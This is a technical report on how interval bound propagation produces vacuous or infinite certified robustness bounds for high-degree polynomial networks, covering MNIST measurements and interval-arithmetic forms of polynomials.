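# Numerical Blow-Up of Certified Bounds in High-Degree Polynomial Networks

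## Certified bounds, interval propagation and polynomial networks

A certified bound is a proven limit on what a neural network can output when its input varies within a given set. Testing cannot supply such a limit, because a network can withstand every attack tried and still fail on another input. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A strong gradient-based attack (200 steps, 10 restarts) found no perturbation that changed the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found one within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

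Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of the common methods for computing certified bounds. It computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, from bounds on the input. In networks built from high-degree polynomials, these bounds can become enormous or even infinite for outputs that are in fact small. They are still valid, but too loose to prove anything useful about the network.

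### The robustness question

A classifier f takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Given an input x₀ with correct class t and a perturbation budget ε, the allowed inputs are all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. Each coordinate may move by at most ε, independently of the others, so the allowed set is a box. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, also clip the box to that range. The network is robust at x₀ if it assigns class t to every input in the box.

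The robustness margin condenses this into one number:

m(ε) = the minimum, over all classes j ≠ t and all allowed x, of fₜ(x) − fⱼ(x).

If m(ε) > 0, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the box. Conventions differ between papers. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) defines the margin with the opposite sign, so negative values mean robust. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures perturbations by Euclidean distance, which gives a ball instead of a box. The difference between the two shapes matters in high dimensions. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, the corners of the ε-box lie at Euclidean distance 28ε from the centre, far outside the ε-ball.

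Nurlanov and colleagues note that computing m(ε) exactly is NP-hard in general. For polynomial networks, Alexandr and colleagues compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary by solving a system of polynomial equations whose solutions, real and complex, are the candidate nearest points. They count 333 candidates for a network with only three inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and cubing as its activation, so the method seems unlikely to work on images.

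Practical certifiers mostly settle for less. They compute a number lₜ that fₜ(x) never falls below on the box, and for each other class a number uⱼ that fⱼ(x) never exceeds. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *DeepBern-Nets*, combine these into a certified lower bound on the margin:

M(ε) = the minimum, over all j ≠ t, of lₜ − uⱼ, which is never greater than m(ε).

A positive M(ε) proves robustness. A negative one leaves the matter open: the network may be vulnerable, or the bound may just be loose.

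A bound is sound if the true output can never violate it, and a certifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed input would change. A complete certifier also decides the cases that an incomplete one leaves open, typically by finding the exact minimum. Gowal and colleagues write that complete methods may need exhaustive enumeration in the worst case, while incomplete methods scale to larger networks but can return loose bounds.

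Soundness alone is a weak property. The margin is at least minus infinity for every network and every input, so a program that always returns minus infinity as its lower bound is a sound certifier, although it never certifies anything. A sound bound too wide to prove anything is usually called vacuous, and an infinite bound is the extreme case. Gowal and colleagues apply the term to whole test sets. On downscaled ImageNet photographs with ε = 1/255, they could not rule out errors on 93.87% of images, which they count as better than vacuous because a random or constant classifier would have a 99.9% error rate.

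Branch-and-bound, a standard way of improving loose bounds, also fails when a bound is infinite. It cuts the input box into smaller boxes and discards any box whose lower bound exceeds an upper bound already found for another, so it can never discard a box whose lower bound is minus infinity.

### The interval rules

IBP needs a rule for each operation in the network. For an affine layer y = Wx + b, take the input limits l and u and form the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2, coordinate by coordinate. Then

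new centre = Wμ + b, and new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The output limits are centre minus radius and centre plus radius. Because the radius rule drops the signs of the weights, contributions to the width add up and never cancel. For one neuron viewed alone this is exact, since some corner of the input box does attain each limit. Looseness enters at the next layer, where IBP treats the neurons as if they could all take their extreme values at once.

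For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the remaining rules are:

- Sum: [a + c, b + d]. For a difference it is [a − d, b − c], so the widths add even under subtraction.
- Product: [min S, max S], where S = {ac, ad, bc, bd} holds the four products of endpoints.

An increasing activation function is easier still, because we only apply it to both endpoints. This covers ReLU, the function max(0, y) that most ordinary networks use. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole computation takes about as much work as two forward passes through the network.

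The endpoint rule can fail for polynomials. On the interval [−1, 2], the endpoints of y² give 1 and 4, yet y² equals 0 in between. The generic fallback is to decompose the polynomial into additions, multiplications and powers, and to bound each one separately as if its operands were independent. This report calls this procedure operation-by-operation IBP. It is sound for any polynomial, but it suffers from the dependency problem, which is the overestimate that arises when a variable occurs several times in a formula and interval arithmetic treats the occurrences as unrelated. For example, bounding y · y on [−1, 2] with the product rule gives [−2, 4], although no square is negative.

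### A network with two hidden neurons

Alexandr and colleagues write out a small network that is convenient for trying the rules by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons that square their input, and two output scores:

h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1,

fₜ = 2h₁² + h₂² + 2 and fⱼ = h₁² + 2h₂² + 1.

At x₀ = (0, 1) with ε = 0.05, both hidden neurons have centre 2. Their radii are (1 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.15 for h₁ and (3 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.2 for h₂, so h₁ lies in [1.85, 2.15] and h₂ in [1.8, 2.2]. By the product rule, h₁² lies in [3.4225, 4.6225] and h₂² in [3.24, 4.84]. The output fₜ is therefore at least 2 × 3.4225 + 3.24 + 2 = 12.085, and fⱼ is at most 4.6225 + 2 × 4.84 + 1 = 15.3025. The certified lower bound on the margin is 12.085 − 15.3025, about −3.22.

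The true margin is fₜ − fⱼ = h₁² − h₂² + 1. Its minimum on this box is 0.3925, at x = (0.05, 0.95). Since the minimum is positive, the network is robust on this box, although IBP failed to prove it.

Part of the gap is avoidable, because the calculation above used the minimum of h₁² in fₜ but its maximum in fⱼ. Gowal and colleagues recommend merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of scores before bounding anything. Here, that means bounding h₁² − h₂² + 1 directly, which gives a lower bound of 3.4225 − 4.84 + 1 = −0.4175, much better but still negative. The rest of the gap comes from the hidden layer, where h₁ reaches 1.85 only at x = (−0.05, 0.95) and h₂ reaches 2.2 only at x = (0.05, 1.05), so no single input produces both of the values used in the bound.

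Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives:

| ε | True margin | IBP bound | IBP bound, last layer merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | −3.22 | −0.42 |
| 0.10 | −0.23 | −7.47 | −1.87 |

At ε = 0.01 both versions certify the prediction. At ε = 0.10 the network is vulnerable, so a correct bound must be negative. The IBP columns alone do not distinguish the second row from the third. This network has only one hidden layer and degree 2, and the numbers stay modest.

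### Polynomial-activation networks

Two families of network have outputs that are polynomials in the input. The first keeps the ordinary layered design, with affine layers alternating with activation functions, and uses a polynomial as the activation. In power form, an activation of degree n is

σ(y) = a₀ + a₁y + a₂y² + … + aₙyⁿ.

Degree means the highest power that occurs; many papers call it "order." The squaring network above is the special case σ(y) = y².

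The same polynomial has another description, in the Bernstein basis. Choose an interval [l, u] and define, for k = 0, 1, …, n,

bₖ(y) = C(n, k) (y − l)ᵏ (u − y)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (u − l)ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. Every polynomial of degree at most n is a weighted sum of these functions, σ(y) = c₀b₀(y) + c₁b₁(y) + … + cₙbₙ(y). The weights cₖ are its Bernstein coefficients, and their minimum and maximum enclose the values of σ on [l, u].

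Unlike power coefficients, Bernstein coefficients depend on the interval. For example, the function y² has Bernstein coefficients (1, −1, 1) on [−1, 1] and (0, 0, 4) on [0, 2]. Khedr and Shoukry make the coefficients trainable parameters, with one set per neuron. They compute l and u for each neuron by propagating the limits of the input domain through the network at every training step, and they store the final values for later use.

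Stacking such layers makes the degree grow quickly. Substituting a polynomial of degree m into one of degree n gives degree mn, because (yᵐ)ⁿ = yᵐⁿ, while affine layers don't change the degree. A network with L activation layers of degree n therefore has an output of total degree nᴸ, unless the weights happen to cancel the leading terms. Three layers of squaring give degree 8, and five layers of degree 6 give degree 7,776. Neither evaluating the network nor running IBP involves writing out this polynomial, because both proceed one layer at a time.

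### Multiplicative polynomial networks

The second family has no activation functions. It obtains its nonlinearity by multiplying affine functions of the input. The version that matters most here comes from Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. For an input vector z, the network starts from x(1) = W₁ᵀz and then computes

x(n) = (Wₙᵀz) ∗ x(n−1) + x(n−1), for n = 2, …, N,

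where ∗ multiplies two vectors element by element. The output is f(z) = C x(N) + β, with one further weight matrix C and a bias β.

Taking out the common factor shows what the recursion does. If wₙ denotes the column of Wₙ that belongs to hidden unit i, then

xᵢ(N) = (w₁ᵀz)(1 + w₂ᵀz)(1 + w₃ᵀz) … (1 + w_Nᵀz).

This is a product of N factors, each of degree 1 in z, so N multiplicative steps, counting the initial linear one, give degree N. Reaching degree 7,776 this way would take 7,776 steps.

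The factored form is also better for IBP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound each step as the single product (1 + wₙᵀz) · xᵢ(n−1), so xᵢ(n−1) occurs once instead of twice. If wₙᵀz lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and xᵢ(n−1) in [1, 2], the recursion as first written gives [−1, 1] + [1, 2] = [0, 3], while the factored version gives [0.5, 1.5] · [1, 2] = [0.5, 3].

Building the polynomial out of factors greatly reduces the number of weights. A general polynomial of degree 4 in the 784 pixels of a small image has about 3.8 × 10¹¹ weights per output in its top-degree term alone. With 25 hidden units, the matrices W₁ to W₄ together contain 78,400 weights. However, the network can represent only the polynomials that such factors produce.

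Both ways of counting degree can apply to one network. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of element-by-element multiplication, describes networks that feed one multiplicative block into the next. The degrees of the blocks multiply, as they do for activations, so N blocks of degree 2 reach degree 2ᴺ.

### Why people build them

Encrypted inference, in which a server runs a network on a client's data without seeing it, almost requires polynomials. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that CKKS, the standard encryption scheme for this task, supports only addition, multiplication and array rotation. It cannot compute ReLU exactly, so designers substitute a polynomial that approximates ReLU over a limited range, and they raise the degree when they need more accuracy. Kern and colleagues also note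 that many of the best current verification tools do not readily apply to high-degree polynomial networks, which helps explain why plain IBP is a natural first thing to try.

Polynomials are also attractive because they are differentiable everywhere, whereas ReLU has a kink at zero. Khedr and Shoukry chose Bernstein activations mainly to make certification easier. They hope to certify properties such as the stability of systems controlled by neural networks and the safety of vehicles steered by such networks.

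Multiplicative networks come largely from work on images. In 2020 experiments by Chrysos and colleagues, they performed well on images, graphs and audio without activation functions. The strongest results, in image generation, face verification and 3D mesh modelling, came from versions that added activation functions. With ordinary activations such as ReLU, those versions are no longer polynomials. Abad Rocamora and colleagues concede that the networks they can verify are still far from the best-performing deep networks.

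## A measured case: bounds that reach minus infinity on MNIST

IBP's bound for the small squaring network fell short of a certificate by a few units at most. On a convolutional network with higher-degree activations, the shortfall can exceed twenty orders of magnitude. Khedr and Shoukry measured this on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Besides the share of images certified, they published the margin bounds, which show how large the failure is.

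### The experiment

Khedr and Shoukry's network, CNNb, has four convolutional layers with 16, 16, 32 and 32 channels, a dense layer of 512 neurons, and a final affine layer that outputs the ten class scores. A Bernstein activation follows each of the first five layers. Raising the degree by one adds one coefficient per neuron, so the parameter counts for degrees 2 and 4 (905,882 and 953,946) imply 24,032 activation neurons. They trained versions with activations of degree 2 to 6, whose outputs can reach total degrees of 32, 243, 1,024, 3,125 and 7,776 respectively.

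They trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an image a small step in the direction that increases the network's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the ε-box. This training makes a network harder to attack, but it does not directly optimize the interval bounds.

For each test image, Khedr and Shoukry then computed the certified lower bound on the margin, M(ε), in two ways. The first was IBP as implemented in auto_LiRPA, a library that is part of the verifier that won the 2022 neural network verification competition. They don't list the operations it bounded, but they write that it ignores the special properties of Bernstein activations, so it is presumably operation-by-operation IBP. The second was their own method, Bern-IBP, which bounds each activation by its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients on the neuron's current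 input interval. Bern-IBP uses the ordinary interval rule for affine and convolutional layers, so the difference between the two bounds should come from the activations.

### Mean bounds by degree and perturbation budget

The table gives the mean of M(ε) over the test images.

| Degree | Method | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IBP | 3.25 | −23.75 | −47.85 | −48.10 |
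| 2 | Bern-IBP | 6.44 | 0.33 | −4.39 | 0.02 |
| 3 | IBP | −31.35 | −145.52 | −13,175.76 | −2.16 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | Bern-IBP | 6.91 | −0.30 | −8.39 | −104.32 |
| 4 | IBP | −109.46 | −1,779.87 | −8.4 × 10¹¹ | −2.53 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | Bern-IBP | 6.75 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −8.36 |
| 5 | IBP | −410.41 | −2.65 × 10³¹ | −∞ | −∞ |
| 5 | Bern-IBP | 6.94 | 2.67 | −0.40 | −7.69 |
| 6 | IBP | −2,429.93 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| 6 | Bern-IBP | 7.05 | 1.13 | −11.63 | −42.75 |

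IBP has a positive mean in only one of the twenty settings, degree 2 at ε = 0.001. It certified no image in the other nineteen, where the best IBP value that Khedr and Shoukry list for any image is −10.33.

At ε = 0.001, the IBP bounds grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 for each additional degree from 3 upwards. At ε = 0.1 they grow much faster, with the mean increasing by a factor of about 4.5 million from degree 2 to 3 and about 10¹³ from degree 3 to 4. This is faster than exponential growth, which would have a roughly constant factor per degree, although Khedr and Shoukry describe the bounds as exponentially looser with rising degree. The factor increases because each activation layer passes an already widened interval to the next.

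The true margins stay finite even where IBP returns −∞, so a bound of −∞ is not evidence that a network is fragile. Bern-IBP is sound, which means that no true margin can lie below its bound. At degree 6 and ε = 0.1, IBP returned −∞ for every image, but the lowest Bern-IBP bound on any image was −72.53, so anything below that value is overestimation. At degree 5 and ε = 0.1, IBP again returned −∞ for every image, but the highest Bern-IBP bound was 2.62, which proves that at least one of those predictions is robust.

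### Averages and individual images

A mean of −∞ can give the wrong impression, since one infinite value is enough to produce it. The appendix tables also give the worst, median and best image, and in several settings these differ enormously:

| Degree | ε | Worst image | Mean | Median | Best image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | −8.25 × 10²⁴ | −2.53 × 10²¹ | −1.91 × 10²⁰ | −1.81 × 10¹⁷ |
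| 5 | 0.01 | −2.29 × 10³⁵ | −2.65 × 10³¹ | −1.88 × 10¹⁰ | −8.78 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.04 | −∞ | −∞ | −2.34 × 10³⁴ | −7.73 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 0.01 | −∞ | −∞ | −1.32 × 10²⁴ | −1.13 × 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | 0.04 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

At degree 6 and ε = 0.01, the median IBP bound was finite, so fewer than half of the images had a bound of minus infinity. But even the best bound was about minus a quadrillion. The bound reached minus infinity for every image only at ε = 0.04.

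The finite averages have the same weakness. At degree 5 and ε = 0.01, the mean is 21 orders of magnitude larger than the median. If the average covers all 10,000 MNIST test images, the worst image accounts for about 86% of it. For bounds spread this widely, the median and the number of infinite values describe the result better than the mean. Khedr and Shoukry report the median but not the number of infinite values.

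The largest finite magnitude in the tables is 2.29 × 10³⁵. The experiments ran in PyTorch, whose default number format cannot hold anything above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Khedr and Shoukry don't state which format they used, but the default would produce finite values just below that limit and infinities beyond it. If they used the default, the infinities are finite bounds too large for the format, and a format with a wider range would return numbers that are just as useless for certification.

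### Finite bounds that certify nothing

Bern-IBP's bounds stay finite in all twenty settings, which is a large improvement, but the mean bound is negative in eleven of them. In the nine settings where the median bound is positive, Bern-IBP certifies at least half of the images. At ε = 0.04 the median is negative for every degree.

Bern-IBP certifies no image in two settings, both at ε = 0.1. Its best bound is −76.27 at degree 3 and −19.47 at degree 6. A bound of −76 is as useless as −∞ for certifying a prediction, but it can be compared with the network's scores, and further refinement can start from it.

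Degree alone does not explain where Bern-IBP does badly. At ε = 0.1, its mean is −104.32 at degree 3, −8.36 at degree 4, and −7.69 at degree 5. The networks were trained separately, so their weights also differ. Because Bern-IBP's bounds do not blow up as IBP's do, these differences can easily affect them more than one step in degree.

### Probably a different network for each ε

In the degree-2 row, the mean Bern-IBP bound falls from 0.33 at ε = 0.01 to −4.39 at ε = 0.04, then rises to 0.02 at ε = 0.1. This rise should be impossible for a single network. A larger box contains the smaller one, so the true margin can only fall or stay the same as ε grows.

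The same rule holds for the bound. In an affine layer, wider inputs never give a narrower output. For the activations, Albool and Shoukry (2026) state in *BernBRS* that when a polynomial is restricted to a smaller interval, each new Bernstein coefficient is a weighted average of the old ones. The new coefficients therefore lie between the old minimum and maximum. Applying these two facts layer by layer shows that Bern-IBP bounds for a fixed network cannot tighten as the box grows.

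The most likely explanation is that Khedr and Shoukry trained a separate network for each ε, probably with PGD at that same budget. They don't say so, and their table of certified accuracies lists only one test accuracy per model, which fits poorly with this explanation. But the worst IBP bound at degree 2 supports it. That bound also improves, from −83.7 at ε = 0.04 to −71.33 at ε = 0.1, which shouldn't happen on a single network either.

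If this inference is right, the changes along a row don't show the effect of ε alone, because the weights change too. The columns don't isolate the effect of degree either, since each degree requires a new network. The individual growth factors are therefore unreliable as constants. This hardly affects the main finding, because the Bern-IBP results confirm on each network separately that the enormous negative values come from the bounding method.

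### From bounds to certified accuracy

Khedr and Shoukry also report certified accuracy, the percentage of test images for which a method proves that no allowed perturbation changes the class. They then ran a 100-step PGD attack and counted the images that withstood it. The truly robust share lies between the certified accuracy and the percentage that withstood the attack. Besides CNNb, they tested a smaller convolutional network, CNNa, and also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

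| Data | Network, degree | ε | IBP | Bern-IBP | Attack ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNNa, 4 | 0.01 | 0% | 88.69% | 95.97% |
| MNIST | CNNa, 4 | 0.03 | 0% | 72.12% | 92.53% |
| MNIST | CNNa, 4 | 0.1 | 0% | 65.22% | 75.27% |
| MNIST | CNNb, 2 | 0.01 | 0% | 80.21% | 95.42% |
| MNIST | CNNb, 2 | 0.03 | 0% | 56.49% | 90.57% |
| MNIST | CNNb, 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 72.35% | 78.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNNa, 6 | 1/255 | 0% | 27.74% | 33.53% |
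| CIFAR-10 | CNNa, 6 | 2/255 | 0% | 33.49% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNNb, 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 28.55% | 42.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNNb, 4 | 2/255 | 0% | 14.70% | 36.73% |

In the first row, IBP certifies none of the predictions, although at least 88.69% of them are robust. For 4.03% of the images, the attack succeeded or the network was already wrong, which leaves 7.28% undecided. The undecided share ranges from 2.32% for the degree-6 network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 to 34.08% for CNNb at ε = 0.03. Bern-IBP was also faster in all ten rows, taking 1.4 to 4.5 seconds against 3.3 to 5.2 seconds for IBP.

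Certified accuracy can be 0% without a blow-up. For CNNb with degree 2 and ε = 0.01, the mean IBP bound is only −23.75, yet the certified accuracy is 0%, as it would be with a bound of −∞. A 0% result also does not isolate the effect of polynomials, because Khedr and Shoukry point out that most certifiers also struggle with ReLU networks trained by PGD. The size of the bounds distinguishes the polynomial networks, because a polynomial activation can widen an interval enormously, whereas ReLU never widens one.

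Some of these percentages also rise with ε, for CNNb on MNIST and for CNNa on CIFAR-10. For CNNa on CIFAR-10, even the upper bound from the attack rises, from 33.53% to 35.81%. A fixed network cannot become more robust as ε grows, so this again suggests that the results for different ε come from separate training runs.

The accuracies and the appendix tables do not fit together perfectly. For CNNb with degree 2 and ε = 0.01, the median Bern-IBP bound is 0.43, while the certified accuracy is 80.21%. Both can hold only if about 30% of all images have bounds between 0 and 0.43, even though the bounds range from −16.56 to 11.24. That is possible but seems unlikely. The figures may come from different training runs, or the accuracies may rest on a tighter bound, such as one that merges the last affine layer with the subtraction of scores. IBP would still fail in either case, because its highest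 bound for any image in that setting is −10.33.

### The published version and later work

Khedr and Shoukry's 2024 AAAI version of the paper reports the same certified accuracies and plots the difference between the two bounds, but it makes weaker claims about certified training than the 2023 preprint. It omits the appendix, so the detailed bounds appear only in the preprint. Those bounds cover one architecture on one dataset and come from the group that designed Bern-IBP. They compare Bern-IBP only with plain IBP, so they don't show how much a more careful general-purpose method would have improved on plain IBP for the same networks.

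Later work from Shoukry's group uses much higher degrees. In *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026), Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues trained networks of up to 150 layers, with activations of degree up to 25, on particle-physics data. Five layers of degree 25 can reach a total degree of nearly ten million, compared with 7,776 for the largest MNIST network above.

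Albool and Shoukry returned to MNIST with fully connected networks whose activations have degree 9. They again used the Bernstein coefficients to bound the activations, but did not repeat the comparison with plain IBP. Instead, they aimed to find the inputs in a box that lead to a chosen set of outputs. As a baseline they adapted CROWN, a method that encloses each activation between two straight lines, to Bernstein layers. In 108 runs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images, the baseline never certified any part of the box as leading to the chosen outputs, although about half of the box did. In 105 of the runs it could not rule out any part of the box either. Loose bounds therefore do not seem limited to the simplest interval rules. However, Albool and Shoukry do not report the size of the baseline's bounds, so these runs cannot confirm the growth measured in 2023. When a bound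 is not finite, their own algorithm leaves the affected region undecided.

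## How one polynomial activation widens an interval

The gap between IBP and Bern-IBP on MNIST starts in the activations, which are easy to study by hand because each maps one number to another. Some of the interval's widening is real, because a steep polynomial moves nearby inputs apart. The rest is overestimation, which depends on how the polynomial is written and how wide the input interval is.

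### The dependency problem

*Introduction to Interval Analysis* (Caprani, Madsen and Nielsen, 2002) credits Ramon Moore with introducing interval analysis in 1959 as a tool for automatically controlling the errors in a computed result. Rounding and measurement errors usually give narrow intervals, but certification applies the same rules to much wider ones.

The dependency problem already appears in squaring a number. *Interval dependency*, a tutorial for the Python library PyUncertainNumber, demonstrates it on [−1, 1]. Squaring the interval gives the true range, [0, 1], but multiplying it by itself gives [−1, 1].

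The product rule gives the exact range of x · y when x and y vary separately. That function equals −1 at x = −1, y = 1, but x · x never equals −1 because its two factors are always equal. In general, interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable in a formula as a separate variable and bounds the resulting function. If each variable in a polynomial formula occurs only once, the computed interval is the exact range.

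*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) uses "dependence" for any overestimate caused by repeated variables, and distinguishes two special forms. Cancellation occurs when terms largely offset each other in ordinary arithmetic but their interval widths add up. Wrapping builds up over long chains of nested operations, such as the layers of a network.

### A cubic, term by term

Khedr and Shoukry use the polynomial f(x) = x³ + x² − x + 1 as an example. When x is in [0.6, 0.8], x³ lies in [0.216, 0.512], x² in [0.36, 0.64] and −x in [−0.8, −0.6]. Adding these intervals and the constant 1 gives [0.776, 1.552]. But f increases throughout [0.6, 0.8], so its true range runs from f(0.6) = 0.976 to f(0.8) = 1.352. The lower limit of 0.776 is too low because it combines x = 0.6 in the first two terms with x = 0.8 in the third.

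The three terms have widths 0.296, 0.28 and 0.2. In the true function, −x falls while the other terms rise, so the true width is 0.296 + 0.28 − 0.2 = 0.376. Interval arithmetic adds all three widths and gets 0.776. The excess is 0.4, twice the input width of 0.2, and it is twice the input width on every interval to the right of x = 1/3, where f is increasing. This is cancellation in Neumaier's sense. No valid bound can be narrower than the true width, which is already almost twice the input width.

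On [0, 1], term-by-term evaluation gives [0, 3]. The function falls from 1 at x = 0 to 22/27 (about 0.815) at x = 1/3, then rises to 2 at x = 1, so its true range is about [0.815, 2].

### Other forms of the same cubic

Rearranging the formula can tighten the bounds. Neumaier (2015), in *Improving interval enclosures*, traces this idea to Moore and bases it on the subdistributive law: for intervals, a(b + c) always lies inside ab + ac. Taking out a common factor therefore never widens a result. Doing so repeatedly gives Horner's form,

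f(x) = ((x + 1)x − 1)x + 1.

A centred form instead measures the change from a point c, usually the midpoint of the interval:

f(x) = f(c) + (x − c) s(x).

For the cubic f(x) = x³ + x² − x + 1, the slope form uses the exact quotient s(x) = (f(x) − f(c))/(x − c) = x² + (c + 1)x + c² + c − 1. The mean-value form instead encloses s(x) by the range of the derivative, 3x² + 2x − 1. On [0.6, 0.8] with c = 0.7, the derivative lies in [1.28, 2.52] and x − c lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so f(x) lies within 0.252 of f(0.7) = 1.133.

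Neumaier also recommends the bicentred form, which uses slopes from two centres. The lower limit uses a point where f is probably smallest, and the upper limit uses a point where f is probably largest. He estimates that the form takes about as much computation as six interval evaluations. For the cubic, the slope at the midpoint is positive on both test intervals, so the two centres are the left and right endpoints.

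| Form | Result on [0, 1] | Width | Result on [0.6, 0.8] | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.815, 2] | 1.185 | [0.976, 1.352] | 0.376 |
| Term by term | [0, 3] | 3 | [0.776, 1.552] | 0.776 |
| Horner | [0, 2] | 2 | [0.968, 1.352] | 0.384 |
| Mean-value | [−1.125, 2.875] | 4 | [0.881, 1.385] | 0.504 |
| Slope, midpoint | [−0.25, 2] | 2.25 | [0.914, 1.352] | 0.438 |
| Bicentred | [0, 2] | 2 | [0.976, 1.352] | 0.376 |

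On [0.6, 0.8], the bicentred form gives the exact range. Neumaier shows that, in exact arithmetic, this happens whenever the function is strictly monotone and the slope enclosures are good enough. On [0, 1], the mean-value form gives a wider interval than plain term-by-term evaluation because the derivative varies from −1 to 4. Neumaier warns in a 2002 review that centred forms usually overestimate heavily on wide boxes.

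Horner's form is nearly exact on [0.6, 0.8] because of where that interval lies. The inner expression x² + x − 1 turns positive at about x = 0.618, and Horner's form gives the exact range of this cubic on any interval to the right of that point. On [0.4, 0.6], it gives a width of 0.248, while the true width is 0.152. Ceberio and Granvilliers (2002), in *Horner's Rule for Interval Evaluation Revisited*, report a factorization that improved on Horner's widths by 25% in their experiments. This improvement is useful but tiny compared with the overestimates on MNIST.

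The choice of form can matter much more when terms nearly cancel. Alefeld (1990), in *On the Approximation of the Range of Values by Interval Expressions*, studies a cubic with zeros at 2 − e, 2 and 2 + e. With e = 0.05, its true range on [1.9, 2.1] is [−0.00075, 0.00075]. Interval evaluation of the form (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3.9975) gives [−0.08075, 0.08075], which is about 108 times too wide. Alefeld instead multiplies the exact range of the quadratic (x − 2)(x − 2.05) by the interval for x − 1.95, which gives [−0.00075, 0.00225], only twice the true width.

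### How the excess shrinks

A bounding method has order s if its excess width is at most a constant times the s-th power of the input width. Neumaier gives order 1 for ordinary interval evaluation, apart from near-singular cases, and order 2 for centred forms. Shrinking the interval around 0.5 makes the difference visible for the cubic:

| Interval | True width | Excess, term by term | Excess, Horner | Excess, mean-value | Excess, slope |
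|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1.185 | 1.815 | 0.815 | 2.815 | 1.065 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.152 | 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.05 |
| [0.49, 0.51] | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| [0.499, 0.501] | 0.0015 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

From the second row on, making the interval ten times narrower makes both the term-by-term excess and the true width ten times smaller, so the computed interval stays about 3.7 times too wide however small ε becomes. For the two centred forms, the excess falls by a factor of about 100 at each step and soon becomes negligible.

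Neumaier's explicit error bound explains the quadratic rate. In exact arithmetic, the excess width of a centred form is at most the width of the interval for s(x) times the width of the input interval, and these two widths shrink together. A program can report the bound along with the result because computing it doesn't require the true range. For the mean-value form on [0.6, 0.8], the bound is 1.24 × 0.2 = 0.248, and the actual excess is 0.128. On [0, 1], the bound is 5, which isn't useful because it exceeds the whole computed width of 4.

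Points where the derivative is zero are difficult even for centred forms, because the true range shrinks quadratically there too. Around x = 1/3, the mean-value form stays about four times too wide however narrow the interval, and the slope form about twice. Term-by-term evaluation is about 200 times too wide on an interval reaching 0.01 to each side. Neumaier describes how, in branch-and-bound, many small boxes pile up near a minimum because their bounds are too loose to discard them.

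### Even powers

For an odd power, the endpoints give the exact range, [aᵏ, bᵏ]. For an even power, if the interval contains zero, the endpoints can miss the minimum, so the correct range is [0, max(|a|, |b|)ᵏ].

Computing a single power by repeated multiplication gives an interval at most twice as wide as the true range. This widening can affect odd powers too. For example, on [−1, 2], y · y · y gives [−4, 8], whereas the true range of y³ is [−1, 8].

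On [−1, 1], the cubic f has the same true range as on [0, 1], about [0.815, 2]. Term-by-term evaluation gives [−1, 4] with the even-power rule and [−2, 4] with x · x in place of x². Horner's form also gives [−2, 4], because it contains no square for the rule to apply to. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) notes that Horner's form often gives tighter results, but it can give a wider interval than term-by-term evaluation with the even-power rule. This matters in practice because activation inputs often include both negative and positive values.

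### A Bernstein activation, operation by operation

A Bernstein activation has a different weakness. With t = (x − l)/(u − l), which runs from 0 to 1 on [l, u], it becomes

σ(x) = the sum over k of cₖ C(n, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Khedr and Shoukry list two standard properties of the basis functions C(n, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ: they are never negative on [l, u], and they add up to 1 at every point. So on [l, u], σ(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients, and |σ(x)| never exceeds max|c|, the largest coefficient magnitude.

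Operation-by-operation IBP uses neither property. On the whole of [l, u], it bounds tᵏ by [0, 1] and (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ by [0, 1], so each basis function gets the interval [0, C(n, k)]. Its upper limit needs t = 1 in one factor and t = 0 in the other. Adding the terms gives

|σ(x)| ≤ the sum over k of |cₖ| C(n, k) ≤ 2ⁿ max|c|,

because the binomial coefficients of degree n add up to 2ⁿ. For n = 6 they are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, which add up to 64.

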